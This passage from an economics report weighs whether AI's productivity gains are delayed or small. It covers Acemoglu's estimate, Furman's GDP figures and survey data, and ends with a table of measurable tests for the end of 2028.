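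Findings that depended on the organisation's rules and processes should hold up better as models improve. A more capable assistant still couldn't grant refunds that Alibaba's rules forbid, or make a security team approve permission changes any faster. Company-level figures have also been slow to change. About the same share of McKinsey's respondents saw any effect on operating profit in 2026 as in 2025, although the models had improved a great deal.

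The two arguments for patience differ on whether companies gained by buying early. If companies are still learning, their early spending was an investment, and a company that waited will have to go through its own productivity dip later. If the tools have only recently become good enough, much of the early spending bought little, and a latecomer can get the same results by starting now. Executives who defend a disappointing 2024 project by pointing to what agents can do today are confusing the two arguments, because better tools now don't show that the earlier spending was an investment.

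### The case that the gains are small

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known argument that there is no large gain on the way. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, using a simple formula:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

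Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and that using it would be worth the cost for about 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all work. To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the first draft of the customer-support study, which gave 27% off labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%:

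4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The formula is reasonable, but the inputs are old. Both experiments used early models, and the 23% comes from a study of software that interprets images, not language models. If using AI became worthwhile for half of the exposed work and cut labour costs there by 40%, the gain would be about 2.1%. That is three times as large but still only 0.2% a year, too little to count as a boom.

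A boom would have to come from things the formula leaves out, mainly new products and faster research. The CFO Survey provides a little evidence that these matter. Companies with the largest implied gains tended to have bought AI to develop products or reach customers rather than to cut costs. Such gains would take longer to appear, because a new product has to find buyers.

Other economists have reached much higher figures with similar methods. Baslandze and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel (2024), who used a framework like Acemoglu's and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, and the high end would add about 13% over a decade. When Aghion and Bunel instead compared AI with past technological revolutions, they estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

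That comparison assumes AI is like electricity and computers, which are favorable precedents because both eventually produced returns. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI has the characteristics of such technologies, but that economies have absorbed them slowly.

The main weakness of the delay argument is that it fits almost any result, since a company can lose money at first whether it has invested wisely or bought something useless. Telling the two apart means looking for the hidden investment, and most companies show little sign of it. The median company in the CFO Survey spent $2,000 on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. These sums leave out staff time spent learning and reorganising, but a company that spent $2,000 has probably not redesigned how it works. Among companies that hadn't invested in AI, 42% thought the technology too immature and 36% said their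 staff weren't trained to use it. If companies like these do go through a dip, most of it is still to come.

### What American statistics show so far

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom has added to American GDP. In November, he put the gain from building data centres at about 0.3% (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). The effect is small because the United States imports about three-quarters of the investment. The stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. None of this comes from companies getting more done with AI. Furman thinks such productivity gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

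In July, Furman gave a rough estimate of AI's contribution to American productivity, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, about 14% in all, and AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point of that. Furman expects AI to raise normal growth in labour productivity from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

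If the half-point figure is right, the United States has already had about three-quarters of the maximum gain Acemoglu estimated for a decade. The two measures differ, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, but the figure still makes his maximum look low.

Furman divides companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to explore AI but haven't yet worked out how to use it. Most aren't using it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Companies are at different points on a J-curve, so the average gain could stay near zero for some time even while a minority do very well.

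In February, Fortune's Jason Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that a Stanford expert saw a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as a sign that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. But Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the rise in productivity growth began before companies had taken up generative AI, and that AI's effect on the national figures has been small so far. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

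Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Yicai that growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, which by his calculation has fallen in 2026. He was arguing against Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, who expects an AI boom to make room for lower interest rates. Academics in a Financial Times poll also dismissed Warsh's claim, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. A fall in total factor productivity would count against the view that the gains have started to arrive, but not against the J-curve itself, which predicts a dip while companies are investing heavily.

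Large technology companies' spending in anticipation of a boom is weak evidence that one is coming. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Their model covers two years, with a 50% chance of a boom in AI-sector productivity each year, or a 75% chance of at least one boom if the years are independent. These odds show how optimistic someone would have to be for the spending to make sense, and that optimism could be mistaken.

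### Telling the two views apart by the end of 2028

Both sides can cite the past few years as support, so the useful evidence will come from forecasts for specific dates. The table's figures for the British companies start with an assumed gain from AI of about 0.2% in the year to November 2026. They then add either the 0.9 points a year the companies expect or two more years at the old pace.

| Measure | If the returns are delayed | If the gains are small |
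|---|---|---|
| Implied gain in the CFO Survey | About 1.8% for 2026 and 3% for 2027 | Stays near 0.6% a year |
| Gain over three years reported by the Bank of England's panel in late 2028 | About 2% | About 0.6% |
| Gain over three years reported by executives in *Firm Data on AI* around the end of 2028 | About 1.4% | About 0.3% |
| Growth in American labour productivity | Towards 2.5% a year | No faster than the recent 2.1% |

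The first three rows are the better tests because they concern AI specifically. They rely on executives' opinions, so a rise would be more convincing if companies' recorded sales per employee also rose. Comparing early and late starters could show which kind of delay it was. If companies needed time to learn, those that reorganised in 2023 and 2024 should pull ahead of similar ones that started in 2026. If the tools were the problem, the late starters should catch up within months.

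The national figures will be hard to interpret. In Furman's simulation, data centres and the stock market push GDP up whether or not the companies that rent the computing power gain anything. In the same simulation, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year if the boom ends. That fall could hide a real gain from AI at ordinary companies.
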